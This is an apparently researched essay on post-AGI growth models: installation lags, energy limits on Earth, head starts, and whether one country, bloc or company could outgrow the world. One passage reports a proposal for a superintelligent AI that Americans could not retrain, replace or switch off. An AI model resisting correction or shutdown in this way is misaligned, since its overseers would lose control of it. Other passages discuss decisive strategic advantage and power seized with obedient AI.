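dK/dt = a × K(t − L)

If K grows as e^(gt), it was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL) at that earlier time. Substituting this into the equation gives the growth rate:

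g = a × e^(−gL)

The growth rate appears on both sides because faster growth makes waiting more costly. With a construction lag of six months, an economy with a = 0.8 grows at 0.59 a year. Making its capital ten times as productive raises growth only to 2.4 a year, about four times as fast. The table gives the doubling times:

| Yearly output per unit of capital (a) | No lag | One-month lag | Six-month lag |
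|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 months | 11 months | 14 months |
| 8 | 4.5 weeks | 7 weeks | 15 weeks |
| 80 | 3 days | 2 weeks | 7 weeks |

At today's capital productivity, eliminating a six-month installation lag shortens the doubling time by about a quarter. If capital were 100 times as productive, eliminating the lag would make growth about 15 times as fast as it would be with the lag. Cheaper machines therefore speed up growth less and less unless builders can also install them faster.

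Companies in a hurry have built large factories quickly. *AI Industrial Takeoff*, the forum version of Binder's first calculation, cites Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which took 168 days to build, so the average lag was probably under three months. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish a large plant in three to six months. Some steps are hard to speed up. Precast concrete takes about two weeks to cure, and an advanced chip spends about 90 days in production, though Binder assumes that AI could cut the chip time to a third.

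The lag would also slow growth in the example with three doublings per halving of cost. By the thirteenth doubling, costs have halved four times and capital is 16 times as productive. If a started at 0.8, it is now 12.8, and the economy would double in about three weeks without a lag, or about eight weeks with an average lag of three months. Experience might shorten construction too, but it can also lower costs without saving time, for example by making concrete cheaper but no faster to set.

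### How much energy and heat the Earth can take

People use about 20 terawatts of power. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, which is 6,000 times as much. The economy's energy use could therefore double only 12 or 13 times before it equalled all the sunlight the planet absorbs.

Solar power on land would reach its limit earlier. By Binder's figures, covering all of Earth's land with his panels would provide about 6,000 terawatts, enough for just over eight doublings, but would leave no room for farms or cities. Before the system reached even 100 terawatts, the panels would use up today's reserves of iodine and caesium, although industry could extract iodine from seawater and Binder thinks designs without caesium should be possible. Known reserves of tin would last until about 500 terawatts, and those of copper until about 1,100.

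Energy sources other than sunlight would overheat the planet. Almost all the energy an economy uses ends up as heat. Solar panels mostly capture sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, but nuclear reactors add new heat. After six doublings, energy use from these other sources would reach about 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight, or 2.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. That is roughly two-thirds of the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. After ten doublings it would be 17 per cent, far more than people could survive.

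Industry on Earth could therefore realistically double its energy use about six to eight times at most. Output could double a few more times if each product took less energy to make, but there is little room for this in metals, where the best plants already use close to the minimum energy physically required.

This ceiling limits how much growth can accelerate as well as how large the economy can become. In the example with three doublings per halving of cost, the economy would reach the ceiling after about five years, when each doubling still took three to six months. Starting from Binder's faster methods, with a first doubling in six months, it would reach the ceiling in about two and a half years, when doublings took six weeks to three months. Reaching doubling times of days or a few weeks on Earth would require much faster learning or an early breakthrough in very small machines.

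## What a head start is worth under steady and accelerating growth

The shorter the doubling time, the more a head start is worth. Suppose two economies of equal size adopt the same robots and factories, but one starts a time h before the other, which stands still until then. If both double every T once they have started, the leader is always h/T doublings ahead, so it is larger by a factor of

R = 2^(h/T)

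Its share of their combined output is R/(1 + R). Each cell of the table gives the ratio, with the leader's share in brackets.

| Head start | T = 23 years (3% growth) | T = 1 year | T = 6 months | T = 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.003 (50.1%) | 1.06 (51.4%) | 1.12 (52.9%) | 2 (66.7%) |
| 6 months | 1.02 (50.4%) | 1.41 (58.6%) | 2 (66.7%) | 64 (98.5%) |
| 1 year | 1.03 (50.7%) | 2 (66.7%) | 4 (80%) | 4,096 (99.98%) |
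| 2 years | 1.06 (51.5%) | 4 (80%) | 16 (94.1%) | 16.8 million (over 99.99%) |

If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of their sizes stays constant. A leader that is twice as large today will still be twice as large in ten years, although the absolute gap will have grown. If output doubles every year, a one-month lead makes the leader only about 6% larger, and a two-year lead still leaves the follower with a fifth of their combined output.

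Starting sizes matter too. An economy a third as large as all its rivals combined has to double 1.6 times to match them. If it doubles every year, that takes 19 months, even if the rivals don't grow.

A head start also takes years to reach its full value, because the changeover from today's economy is slow. In Binder's simple model of the changeover, 13 per cent of GDP goes to a robotic sector that grows at a rate of 0.6 a year. A one-year head start should eventually make the leader 1.8 times as large as its rival, but the leader has only 6 per cent more capital after its first year, 38 per cent more after five years and 78 per cent more after ten.

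### When one economy grows faster

A lasting difference in growth rates compounds. If two economies start at the same size, and one doubles every 10 months and the other every 12, then after ten years the first has doubled 12 times and the second 10 times. The first is then four times as large as the second, and after 20 years it is 16 times as large.

Differences in saving could easily be bigger than this. By Binder's figures, output doubles about every 10 months if owners reinvest the whole surplus and every 20 months if they reinvest half. If the leader starts two years early but reinvests only half, its economy is 2.3 times as large as its rival's when the rival starts. A rival that reinvests everything catches up within two years, and two years after that its economy is 2.3 times as large as the leader's.

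Binder's growth rates for individual countries also differ widely. France would grow at 0.68 a year and Germany at 0.39, so if their economies started at the same size, France's would be 18 times as large after ten years. But countries would probably copy each other's production methods, so such a large difference in growth rates is unlikely to last.

### Growth that depends on an economy's own size

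A lead can also compound when both economies follow the same rule. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers superexponential growth in which a larger economy grows faster simply because it is larger. Output follows

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

where Y0 is output at the start and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k × Y, so doubling an economy's size doubles its growth rate. With k = 0.01 and starting sizes of 2 and 1, the formula gives:

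| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Ratio | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 1% | 2 | 67% |
| 20 | 3.3 | 3.3% | 1.25 | 1.25% | 2.7 | 73% |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 1.67 | 1.7% | 6 | 86% |
| 45 | 20 | 20% | 1.82 | 1.8% | 11 | 92% |
| 49 | 100 | 100% | 1.96 | 2% | 51 | 98% |

By the formula, the larger economy would become infinite in year 50.

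The smaller economy reaches a size of 2 in year 50, so it follows the same curve as the larger one, always 50 years behind. The ratio of their sizes rises because more and more of the larger economy's doublings fit into that 50-year gap.

Davidson's example starts with one economy 50 per cent larger than the other, which is a 14-year lead at 3 per cent growth. He reasons that if output eventually doubles every two years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large. This is true only if output keeps doubling every two years for 14 years, but under his formula growth soon becomes faster than that. If the leader grows at 3 per cent now, it would be only about seven times as large as the other economy when its doubling time reached two years. It would have 99 per cent of their combined output only when its doubling time had fallen to about six weeks.

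This effect depends entirely on the assumption that each economy's growth rate is set by its own size alone. That makes sense if a larger economy does more research and gains more production experience, and if none of this knowledge reaches the other economy through trade or copying. If growth rates depended instead on the economies' combined size, both would accelerate together, and the larger one would stay twice as large. Today's economies look more like the second case, since American output is about eight times Britain's but does not grow eight times as fast.

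The result is less extreme in the earlier example of an experience curve, in which every three doublings halve the doubling time. If each economy learns only from its own production, a one-year head start makes the leader twice as large as the follower after three years, four times as large after four and a half, and eight times as large after five. By then the leader would be close to the limit on industrial energy use on Earth.

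### Leads that fade and leads that widen

In reality some knowledge would spread and some would not. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, modelled two blocs of countries that differ in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in how much hardware they have. Left to itself, the gap in quality follows

dx/dt = λx

where x is the logarithm of the ratio between the two blocs' technology. If λ is −0.14, the gap halves about every five years as the follower catches up. If λ is positive, better AI helps the leader to improve its AI further, and the gap widens.

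A gap can widen even when λ is negative, because wider use of AI provides experience that improves it, and better AI encourages wider use. As long as hardware is plentiful, the gap grows if the product of the strengths of these two effects is larger than the product of the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would close on their own. In one of Sytsma's examples, the first product is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the second is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the gap widens.

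Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values, giving the leader a temporary advantage that lasted from 3 to 24 months. These are the results after 20 years when investment responds quickly to differences in productivity:

| Length of head start | Conditions under which the gap fades | Gap widens but stays below 100-fold | Leader's income at least 100 times the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
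| 3 months | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 6 months | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 12 months | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 24 months | 22% | 16% | 62% |

A longer head start makes extreme gaps more common but hardly affects how often the gap fades, because fading depends on the feedbacks, which don't change with the length of the head start.

The percentages depend heavily on the range of values Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew λ evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so the technology gap widened by itself in about 62 per cent of runs. These runs produced 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps. At the top of the range the model also gives absurd results, with an initial technology lead of about 10 per cent growing in 20 years to a ratio with more than 900 digits.

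### One company against the rest of the world

Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow everyone else. In his example, a company with a monopoly on the most advanced AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months before its rivals catch up in AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of capital. To pass that within nine months, the company has to double its capital every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion.

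If capital doubled once a year, as Davidson and Binder estimate for the first robotic economies, the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months. It would need more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion, even if nobody else grew. With a doubling time of four months, the fast end of Binder's central range for better production methods, it would have $4.8 trillion after nine months.

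Changing the starting figures does not help the company much. If the rest of the world had only $200 trillion, the company would need one fewer doubling. If the company had a six-month lead and $250 billion, which seems less generous but still enormous for one company, its capital would have to double every 17 days. Learning from production would relax the requirement somewhat. If every three doublings halved the doubling time, the first doubling could take about seven and a half weeks.

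Construction time makes monthly doubling especially hard. With an average lag of three months between paying for equipment and using it, capital would have to be about 80 times as productive as it is today to double every month. Even Binder's fast-copying solar power system could take up to a month to double.

Davidson said he would bet against such rapid growth immediately after AGI. He later decided that the nine months should start after AI had rapidly improved its own software, which made the scenario more plausible to him. Much better AI could design better factories, but the company would still need to finish building them within weeks.

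### What happens when growth reaches a ceiling

If growth levels off, the rival catches up. Suppose each economy almost doubles its output in its first year and slows down smoothly as it approaches a limit of ten times its starting size. A leader with a two-year head start is 3.1 times as large as its rival when the rival begins, but only 2.1 times as large two years later and 1.2 times as large five years later.

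The same thing happens after superexponential growth. If both economies in Davidson's formula had to stop growing at a size of 100, the larger one would stop in year 49, when it was 51 times as large as the other. The smaller one would reach 100 in year 99, 50 years later. A head start therefore gives the leader an advantage only until the laggard reaches the ceiling too, though that advantage can become very large if growth has accelerated.

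This assumes that each economy has its own ceiling and that the leader does nothing to lower its rival's. If both draw on one limited stock of resources, whatever the leader takes is lost to the laggard. Forethought gives the example of a country that produces 90 per cent of world output and uses its temporary lead to claim 90 per cent of new resources in space. The country would keep its advantage after technology stopped improving, because the others could copy its machines but not get an equal share of the resources.

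### Bostrom on how long a lead has to be

In his 2014 book on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made an influential argument about how long a lead a project would need to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He used that term for an advantage large enough to allow complete world domination. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of the relevant chapter, he thought a lead of some months could be enough if the leading project reached superintelligence before anyone else. The leader might then stop its rivals from catching up. He also thought the leading project could win "even if the takeoff is not fast", where takeoff means the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence.

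Bostrom compares the length of the lead with the speed of development, as the formula 2^(h/T) does. If AI takes days to go from human level to superintelligence, a project three months behind has hardly started when the leader finishes. If the change takes decades, three months make little difference. But he was writing about AI capability, which could improve much faster than factories can multiply. A six-month lead might be very long in software, but if factories double once a year, it gives the leader only 1.4 times as many factories.

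In an online discussion of the chapter hosted by Katja Grace (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would give the leader a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised everyone else. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Another participant mentioned an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the world. Christiano pointed out that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output. At one doubling a year, the increase would take more than 13 years.

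Christiano described a faster route, in which a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might suddenly hold 90 per cent of their value if AI research became far more important than everything else. He thought this unlikely because other people would have to miss the change coming.

Members of the group also disagreed about whether the United States could have used its few early atomic bombs to dominate the world. One thought it could have, by bombing Soviet cities and building more bombs before the Soviet Union could recover. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and manufacturing to Germany in 1941–42, and would probably have survived the loss of a few cities. The United States kept its monopoly on atomic bombs for four years, so a long lead in a powerful weapon does not guarantee domination, at least when the country that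 has it chooses not to attack.

Kokotajlo argued from historical analogies in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a lead can be decisive even without sudden progress. If technology advanced 10 to 100 times faster than it does now, a six-month lead would equal 5 to 50 years of progress at today's rate. Armies with weapons 50 years apart are much less evenly matched than armies that differ only in size, so the technological lead could matter far more than having 1.4 times as many factories. However, the leader would have to turn its designs into weapons within those six months, and many new factories take at least that long to build.

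## Whether other countries could keep up with the leader

A country with a head start would not grow in isolation. Other countries could trade with one another, copy its machines, withhold parts it cannot make, or attack it. In his August 2025 note for Forethought, Davidson asked whether the leader could still outgrow everyone else, without using force or breaking international norms. He called his conclusions tentative. The argument has three premises:

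1. After AGI, growth becomes superexponential, because output can pay for more AI and robot labour, which in turn produces more output.
2. Each country's growth rate depends on its own output, so the largest economy grows fastest.
3. Growth eventually becomes very fast, with output doubling every couple of years or less.

If all three premises hold, the largest economy eventually produces more than 99 per cent of world output. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. If they are right, the first and third premises are false. His own objections mostly concern the second, which treats each country as a closed economy.

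### Trade and the need for a majority

Countries that trade freely with each other grow more like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country got the new technology at once and the others traded among themselves, their bloc would be three times as large as the United States and would outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson doubts that the United States could reach a majority by bargaining with other countries one at a time, since its share would shrink if they refused.

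He thinks AI could lead to one country producing most of the world's output, and compares the United States with Britain, whose share of world output rose from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. The United States now produces $1 for every $3 produced elsewhere. If its output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would produce $8 for every $3 elsewhere, or 73 per cent of the total. China now produces $1 for every $4 produced elsewhere, and the same relative growth would raise its share to 67 per cent.

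The British comparison only weakly supports this. Britain's rise took 400 years, more than half of them before steam-powered factories. A country with 1 per cent of world output can also expand by trading with a world far larger than itself, but this gets harder as its share approaches half. Britain never came close to a majority of world output, and other countries soon copied its machines.

To produce a majority of the world's output, the United States would need its output to go through only 1.6 more doublings than the rest of the world's. In Binder's model of the changeover to a robotic economy, with factories running around the clock and a half-year construction lag, that takes about five years if no other economy grows.

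### Blocs and their members

If the United States and its allies acted as a bloc, they would start with more than half of world output. Some of them have begun to organise around AI. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan, which makes chip-making equipment, and Qatar, which invests in data centres. The members' economies grew by an average of 2.5 per cent a year between late 2022 and late 2025, compared with 1.1 per cent for the G7 group of rich countries. This does not show that membership speeds growth, because countries with strong technology industries were the most likely to join.

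A bloc that outgrew everyone else might later split. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of world output. If 51 of them outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could outgrow the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and that the risk is lower for a single country because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away. One reader of the Forethought post questioned whether governments could do this, because they draw much of their power from their populations and might be unable to restrain the owners of AI if everyone else became poor by comparison.

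Smaller allies could bargain while the leader still needs them. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* proposes that countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea demand access to the best American AI on the same terms as American companies. If the United States refused, they could stop supplying it with chips and side with China. The threat would weaken as the United States pulled ahead, so these countries would have to make it early.

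As a fallback, the same post suggests that the United States build superintelligent AI that refuses to crush other countries. This would be binding only if Americans could not retrain the AI, replace it or switch it off. The post concedes that Americans might find this insane and that other countries would find it very hard to verify.

### The cost of going it alone

No country makes everything that a robotic economy needs. Davidson's main example is chips. If trade stopped, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML has learned about making chip-printing machines.

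Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy doubled every year, it would regain its former size in 19 months. It could instead cut its ties gradually, so that its output never fell, or use the threat of leaving to negotiate a deal that preserved its lead. He concludes that a country set on dominance might well accept the loss.

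This conclusion depends on everyone losing the same proportion of their output. Suppose the leader starts with 60 per cent of world output. If its output falls to a third and everyone else's falls only to a half, the two sides end up equal and the leader loses its majority. Losses that unequal are quite possible, because one missing machine can stop a whole production line. But the other countries would lose access to the leader's AI, which could make their losses larger than the leader's.

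### Copying, and factories in other countries

Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously than his other objections. Followers can copy technology that the leader had to invent, which is why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century. AI spreads in similar ways. OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, with a graph showing that more computing during this reasoning improved the results. According to Davidson, the announcement alone made such models much easier to reproduce. Customers can also train their own models on the answers they buy, or take a robot apart to learn how it works.

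AI would be most valuable in combination with factories and workers, and most of those would be outside the leading country. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling German workers how to build robots with existing German machines. Those robots, and the robots they built, would be in Germany. If several American AI companies competed for the work, the German firms might keep most of the profit, and the German government could tax the rest.

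When an American company sells the technology to a foreign firm, both benefit, but other foreign firms also learn something about the technology. No single company bears the harm from this, so none has much reason to hold back. The American government could ban these sales, but its companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese rivals.

Davidson expects that one country could outgrow the rest only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. A US effort against other democracies would conflict with American values and make Americans poorer in the short run. He thinks the United States and its allies would more likely try to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending today's export controls on AI chips. One country could also outgrow the rest if a small group seized power with the help of obedient AI and then controlled all foreign trade.

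The US Council of Economic Advisers lists "global dominance through technology exports" among the current administration's aims, though the administration also restricts chip sales to China. Exports bring money and influence, but they also help other countries learn the technology.

### Whether a large AI lead would stop the copying

Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson in the discussion under the Forethought post, arguing that leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If AI made the leader's technology advance 100 times as fast as normal, engineers abroad would still need months or years to take apart a new product and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. There would also be fewer leaks once AI systems had replaced the human researchers who might talk or spy.

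Davidson replied that copying starts with more clues than inventing does, so AI should speed it up at least as much. The two then realised that Kokotajlo was imagining rival engineers with no comparable AI, while Davidson was imagining ones who could use Chinese AI that was six months behind, and perhaps American AI as well.

Davidson accepted that a six-month gap could be huge if AI was rapidly improving its own software. He compared it to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. German firms with the weaker AI might then copy too slowly to keep up. But he expected this burst of software progress to end eventually, and followers would then have nearly equal AI. They could catch up if the industrial expansion still had years to go.

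Kokotajlo thought the leader would be too far ahead by then. He argued that even a small country or a single company with a six-month lead could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it. His example was Israel, which would sell software, drugs and entertainment, spend the proceeds on minerals and other materials, and mass-produce advanced robots while the United States was still converting its first factories. He conceded that the United States would probably catch up quickly because it has more than ten times Israel's computing power, so he assumed for the example that the lead would last.

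Israel produces about half a per cent of world output. To match the rest of the world's combined output within six months, even if no other economy grew, it would have to double its economy every 24 days. The United States would have to double its economy in a little under four months, which is slightly faster than the fast end of Binder's central range for better use of known production methods. A six-month lead could therefore give a large country a majority of world output if construction went extremely well, but a small country would need an entirely different technology.

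Kokotajlo put the chance that superintelligent AI could develop something like nanobots in under three months at more than 5 per cent but less than 50, and Davidson agreed that it was above 5 per cent.

Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about companies that own scarce equipment. Davidson pointed out that ASML could wait six months and deal with the second-best AI company, so it might demand a large share of the profits. Kokotajlo answered that the leader could hack ASML, buy it, bribe its employees or go directly to its suppliers. Davidson thought hacking would fail because ASML keeps its secrets in people's heads and on computers with no internet connection. He thought going to the suppliers would take many months because ASML's factories contain years of the suppliers' output. He considered Kokotajlo's best argument to be that the leader might sabotage rival AI projects and keep its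 monopoly for years.

The reasoning about leaks comes from Kokotajlo's 2019 post arguing that gradual progress could still give one project a decisive advantage. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later called one of that post's key arguments "importantly flawed" and offered an improved version.

Secrecy also costs more when the economy is growing fast. A company that keeps its best technology to itself earns less than a rival that sells its own, so it soon has less to spend on computers and factories. To avoid falling behind, it could sell AI services without revealing how they work, or rely on a government that taxes the rest of the economy to support it. The second option favours large countries over companies and small states.

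### Where investors would send the robots

Even if every country had the same AI, investors might not spread their robots evenly. *Automation and Growth Patterns in an Open Economy* (Momoda, Ogawa and Shimizu, 2024) models two countries in which robots can cross the border freely but workers cannot. Owners send each robot wherever it earns most.

As robots multiply, they take over tasks at which people are relatively better, so each new robot adds less output than the one before. However, each one always adds at least θ, the amount a robot produces in a year when robots do all the work. The leader, the country with the higher θ, can therefore keep adding robots that each produce at least that much. Robots go to the other country only until one more would produce less there than the leader's θ. After that, all additional robots go to the leader and the other country's output stops growing,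 however small the difference in θ.

For growth to continue indefinitely, the leader's θ must exceed δ + ρ, where δ is the share of robots that wears out each year and ρ measures people's impatience to consume. Consumption then grows in the long run at the rate

g = θ − δ − ρ

Suppose a robot worth $100 produces $20 a year in the leading country and $18 in the follower, a tenth of the robots wear out each year, and ρ is 4 per cent. If the follower banned foreign investment, its output and consumption would eventually grow by 4 per cent a year. If it allowed foreign investment, its output would stagnate, but its people's consumption would grow by 6 per cent a year because they would own robots in the leading country. Momoda and colleagues conclude that allowing foreign investment makes the follower's people better off.

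They would be better off only as long as the leader's government let foreigners keep their profits. A country that lived on income from robots abroad would have little industry to defend itself or retaliate with. The model also treats each country's people as a single household, so it does not show what would happen to workers who owned no robots.

The result also requires the difference in productivity to last. If the follower copied the leader's methods and became slightly better at using them, the robots would move the other way. The model also omits limits on land and energy, which would push robots abroad as the leader's territory filled up. It shows how mobile capital could magnify a small advantage, while Davidson's German example shows why production might start out widely spread.

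Momoda and colleagues also examined 62 countries from 1994 to 2019. Faster growth in the number of robots was associated with faster GDP growth in countries that already had many robots per worker, but not in the others. This fits their theory but does not prove that robots caused the growth. Robots in that period also did only a small part of the work in any country.

### How fast AI and industry spread today

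AI models currently spread within months. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run them. Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reported in December 2026 that the engineer Sebastian Raschka had measured how far open models lag behind closed ones. He compared each open model's release date with that of the earliest publicly available closed model that scored at least as well on a fixed set of tests. The lag was usually between two and six months. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for China's DeepSeek-R1, 175 for Amazon's Ergo and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

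Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The software organisation Mozilla estimated 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. These comparisons exclude any stronger models that companies have kept for their own use, so the real lag may be longer.

Having a model also doesn't mean being able to use it widely. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up for it needs at least 64 AI chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top model, a wider gap than a four-month lag would suggest.

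Chinese developers also train their models on the answers of stronger American models, a practice called distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice for an investigation that NDTV published as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. In one 2024 project, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to improve an Alibaba model. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, but it can transfer chosen skills to smaller, cheaper models. The Chinese government is encouraging distillation as a way to bring AI into factories.

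Blocking distillation would probably not stop Chinese companies from keeping up. According to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, distillation contributed at most a little to Kimi K3, and Moonshot, its developer, is simply very good at building models.

Export controls have not stopped them either, partly because companies can get around the controls. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train models in South-East Asian data centres on Nvidia chips that the United States barred from China in April 2025. In November 2026, NDTV reported that Washington would tighten the controls again.

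The ability to make advanced chips spreads much more slowly than the AI models that run on them. China has spent nearly $100 billion on a fund for its chip industry since 2014, according to Tobin's *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding*, but Semafor reported that Nvidia was still far ahead of its Chinese competitors in late 2025. Capabilities in other industries spread faster than chipmaking but more slowly than AI models. China became a leader in electric vehicles, batteries and solar panels during a decade in which the government pushed companies to make high-technology goods that the country had previously imported.

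It is unclear whether robot factories would spread as slowly as chip plants. If output doubled every year and followers lagged by four months, the leader's output would be only 26 per cent larger than theirs. If they lagged by ten years, it would be about 1,000 times as large, unless the leader ran into physical limits first. AI engineers might shorten the delay by helping followers design equipment, but the followers would still have to build it.

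### China's factories and speed of construction

Tobin notes that China produces about a fifth of world GDP but a third of the world's manufactured goods. The manufacturing share is more relevant to a self-reproducing industry. If China's manufacturing output doubled just once more than everyone else's, it would equal the rest of the world's combined.

The United States leads in AI. Private investors there put more than $470 billion into AI between 2013 and 2024, compared with roughly $50 billion in the European Union, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. But one country might develop the best AI while another is better placed to build robots with it. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* calls it "genuinely unclear" which country would win an industrial explosion.

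Authoritarian governments might also build faster, because they can overrule planning objections, direct bank lending and hold down consumption. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a robot factory takes less than half as long in China as in most Western countries. In Binder's changeover model, shortening the average lag from a year to six months makes the first doubling come a year and a half sooner. That year and a half is more than four times the current lag between open and closed AI models.

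But China's speed may have little to do with authoritarian rule. Tesla, an American company, built its Shanghai plant just as quickly with local builders, suppliers and permits. A democracy could copy much of that in an emergency, as American arms production during the Second World War suggests. Governments that direct investment can also waste it, as China's empty cities show.

Political control might matter more for secrecy. Davidson thinks the United States would struggle to stop its companies from selling technology abroad, and a government with more power over its companies might find this easier. But many Chinese companies have so far published their models for anyone to use.

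### Whether rivals would use force

Davidson left military action out of his argument. In an exchange that Davidson posted under the Forethought article, Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, objected that a larger economy does not bring complete world domination as long as other countries can retaliate with nuclear weapons. The American economy is 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, but the United States cannot dictate to either.

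Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this. He answered that a country so far ahead would probably find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces at some point, and that a few independent countries on Earth would matter little to a power that controlled the rest of the solar system.

The first answer gives nuclear-armed rivals a reason to act early, because a government that expects to lose its deterrent in five years is in a stronger position now than it will be later. But it would have to recognise the danger in time, and in Binder's model the first year or two of the changeover look like an ordinary investment boom. The leader may also have nuclear weapons, which would make an open attack extremely dangerous.

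If output doubles every year, bombing half of the leader's industry would set it back by only about a year. Cutting off an essential imported part could do more, because it would slow every later doubling until the leader learned to make the part itself. A rival could do this without military force if it controlled the supply or persuaded the country that did. Kokotajlo therefore made his prediction about small countries conditional on no war and no strong embargo, though he suspected that an embargo might not work.

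The leader could reduce the risk of attack by sharing the gains or credibly promising to respect other countries' independence. But sharing its technology widely would shrink its lead.

### What dominance would require

The number of doublings a country or bloc needs, beyond whatever growth the rest of the world achieves, depends on where it starts.

| Starting share of world output | Extra doublings for 50% | For 90% | For 99% |
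|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (roughly Israel) | 7.6 | 10.8 | 14.3 |
| 20% (China) | 2.0 | 5.2 | 8.6 |
| 25% (United States) | 1.6 | 4.8 | 8.2 |
| 55% (a bloc with a small majority) | none | 2.9 | 6.3 |

At the growth rates that Binder considers achievable with present technology, the United States would need about nine years to reach 90 per cent, and only if the rest of the world did not grow at all in that time. A lead of a few months in AI would not be enough. The American government would have to keep robots, machine tools and chip-making equipment from every other country for most of a decade, while American companies gave up those sales.

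No country may be able to reach a 99 per cent share of world output on Earth. If the United States did so without shrinking other countries' economies, world output would be 75 times its current size. Without large gains in energy efficiency, that growth would use up most or all of the six to eight doublings in energy use that the planet can realistically take.

Much faster growth would make it easier for one country to dominate. If US output doubled every three months, the United States could go from 25 to 90 per cent of world output in 14 months. It would need to keep its monopoly on the best AI for at least that long and build most new factories within weeks.

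A bloc that starts with a majority has the easiest path to staying ahead, particularly if larger economies grow faster, because its lead would then widen without any further head start. Its members would have to stay together, stop their companies from selling the key technologies to outsiders, and have their own supply of every essential part. Their rivals would also have to decide against war while they could still win one.

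## Starting a self-expanding industry off Earth

Industry on Earth can realistically double its energy use only about six to eight times, so growth much beyond that would have to happen in space. The Moon and the asteroids have raw materials and sunlight but no machines or suppliers, so local industry has to grow from a seed, the first equipment sent from Earth. Freight is expensive, so designers want the seed to be light. But a light seed cannot make all of its own parts, and the rest have to keep coming from Earth.

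### How imports grow with the colony

Suppose a 100-tonne plant on the Moon doubles every year and has 95 per cent closure, so it makes all but 5 per cent of its own mass. In the first year it adds 100 tonnes and imports 5. In the tenth year it adds 51,200 tonnes and imports 2,560. A seed of mass M with closure c needs imports in year n of

(1 − c) × M × 2^(n−1)

For a 100-tonne seed, this gives:

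| Closure | Imports in year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 t | 160 t | 5,120 t | 10,230 t |
| 95% | 5 t | 80 t | 2,560 t | 5,115 t |
| 99% | 1 t | 16 t | 512 t | 1,023 t |
| 99.9% | 0.1 t | 1.6 t | 51 t | 102 t |

Halving the imported share delays the problem by only one doubling, so the plant has to keep raising its closure to keep growing exponentially on limited deliveries. If the imported share halved every year, from 5 per cent to 2.5 and then 1.25, the plant would need only 5 tonnes of imports a year however large it became.

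Closure by mass also understates how much a plant depends on Earth. In *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, Turyshev (2026), of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, points out that structural material cannot replace a missing sensor or catalyst. A plant with 99 per cent closure could therefore stop because it lacks a part weighing a few grams. Turyshev also modelled a pilot plant that makes 100 tonnes of goods a year for a settlement. The plant takes three years to reach full output and still needs imported inputs. Over ten years, it cuts deliveries from Earth from 1,000 tonnes to 419.

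### A factory made from lunar soil

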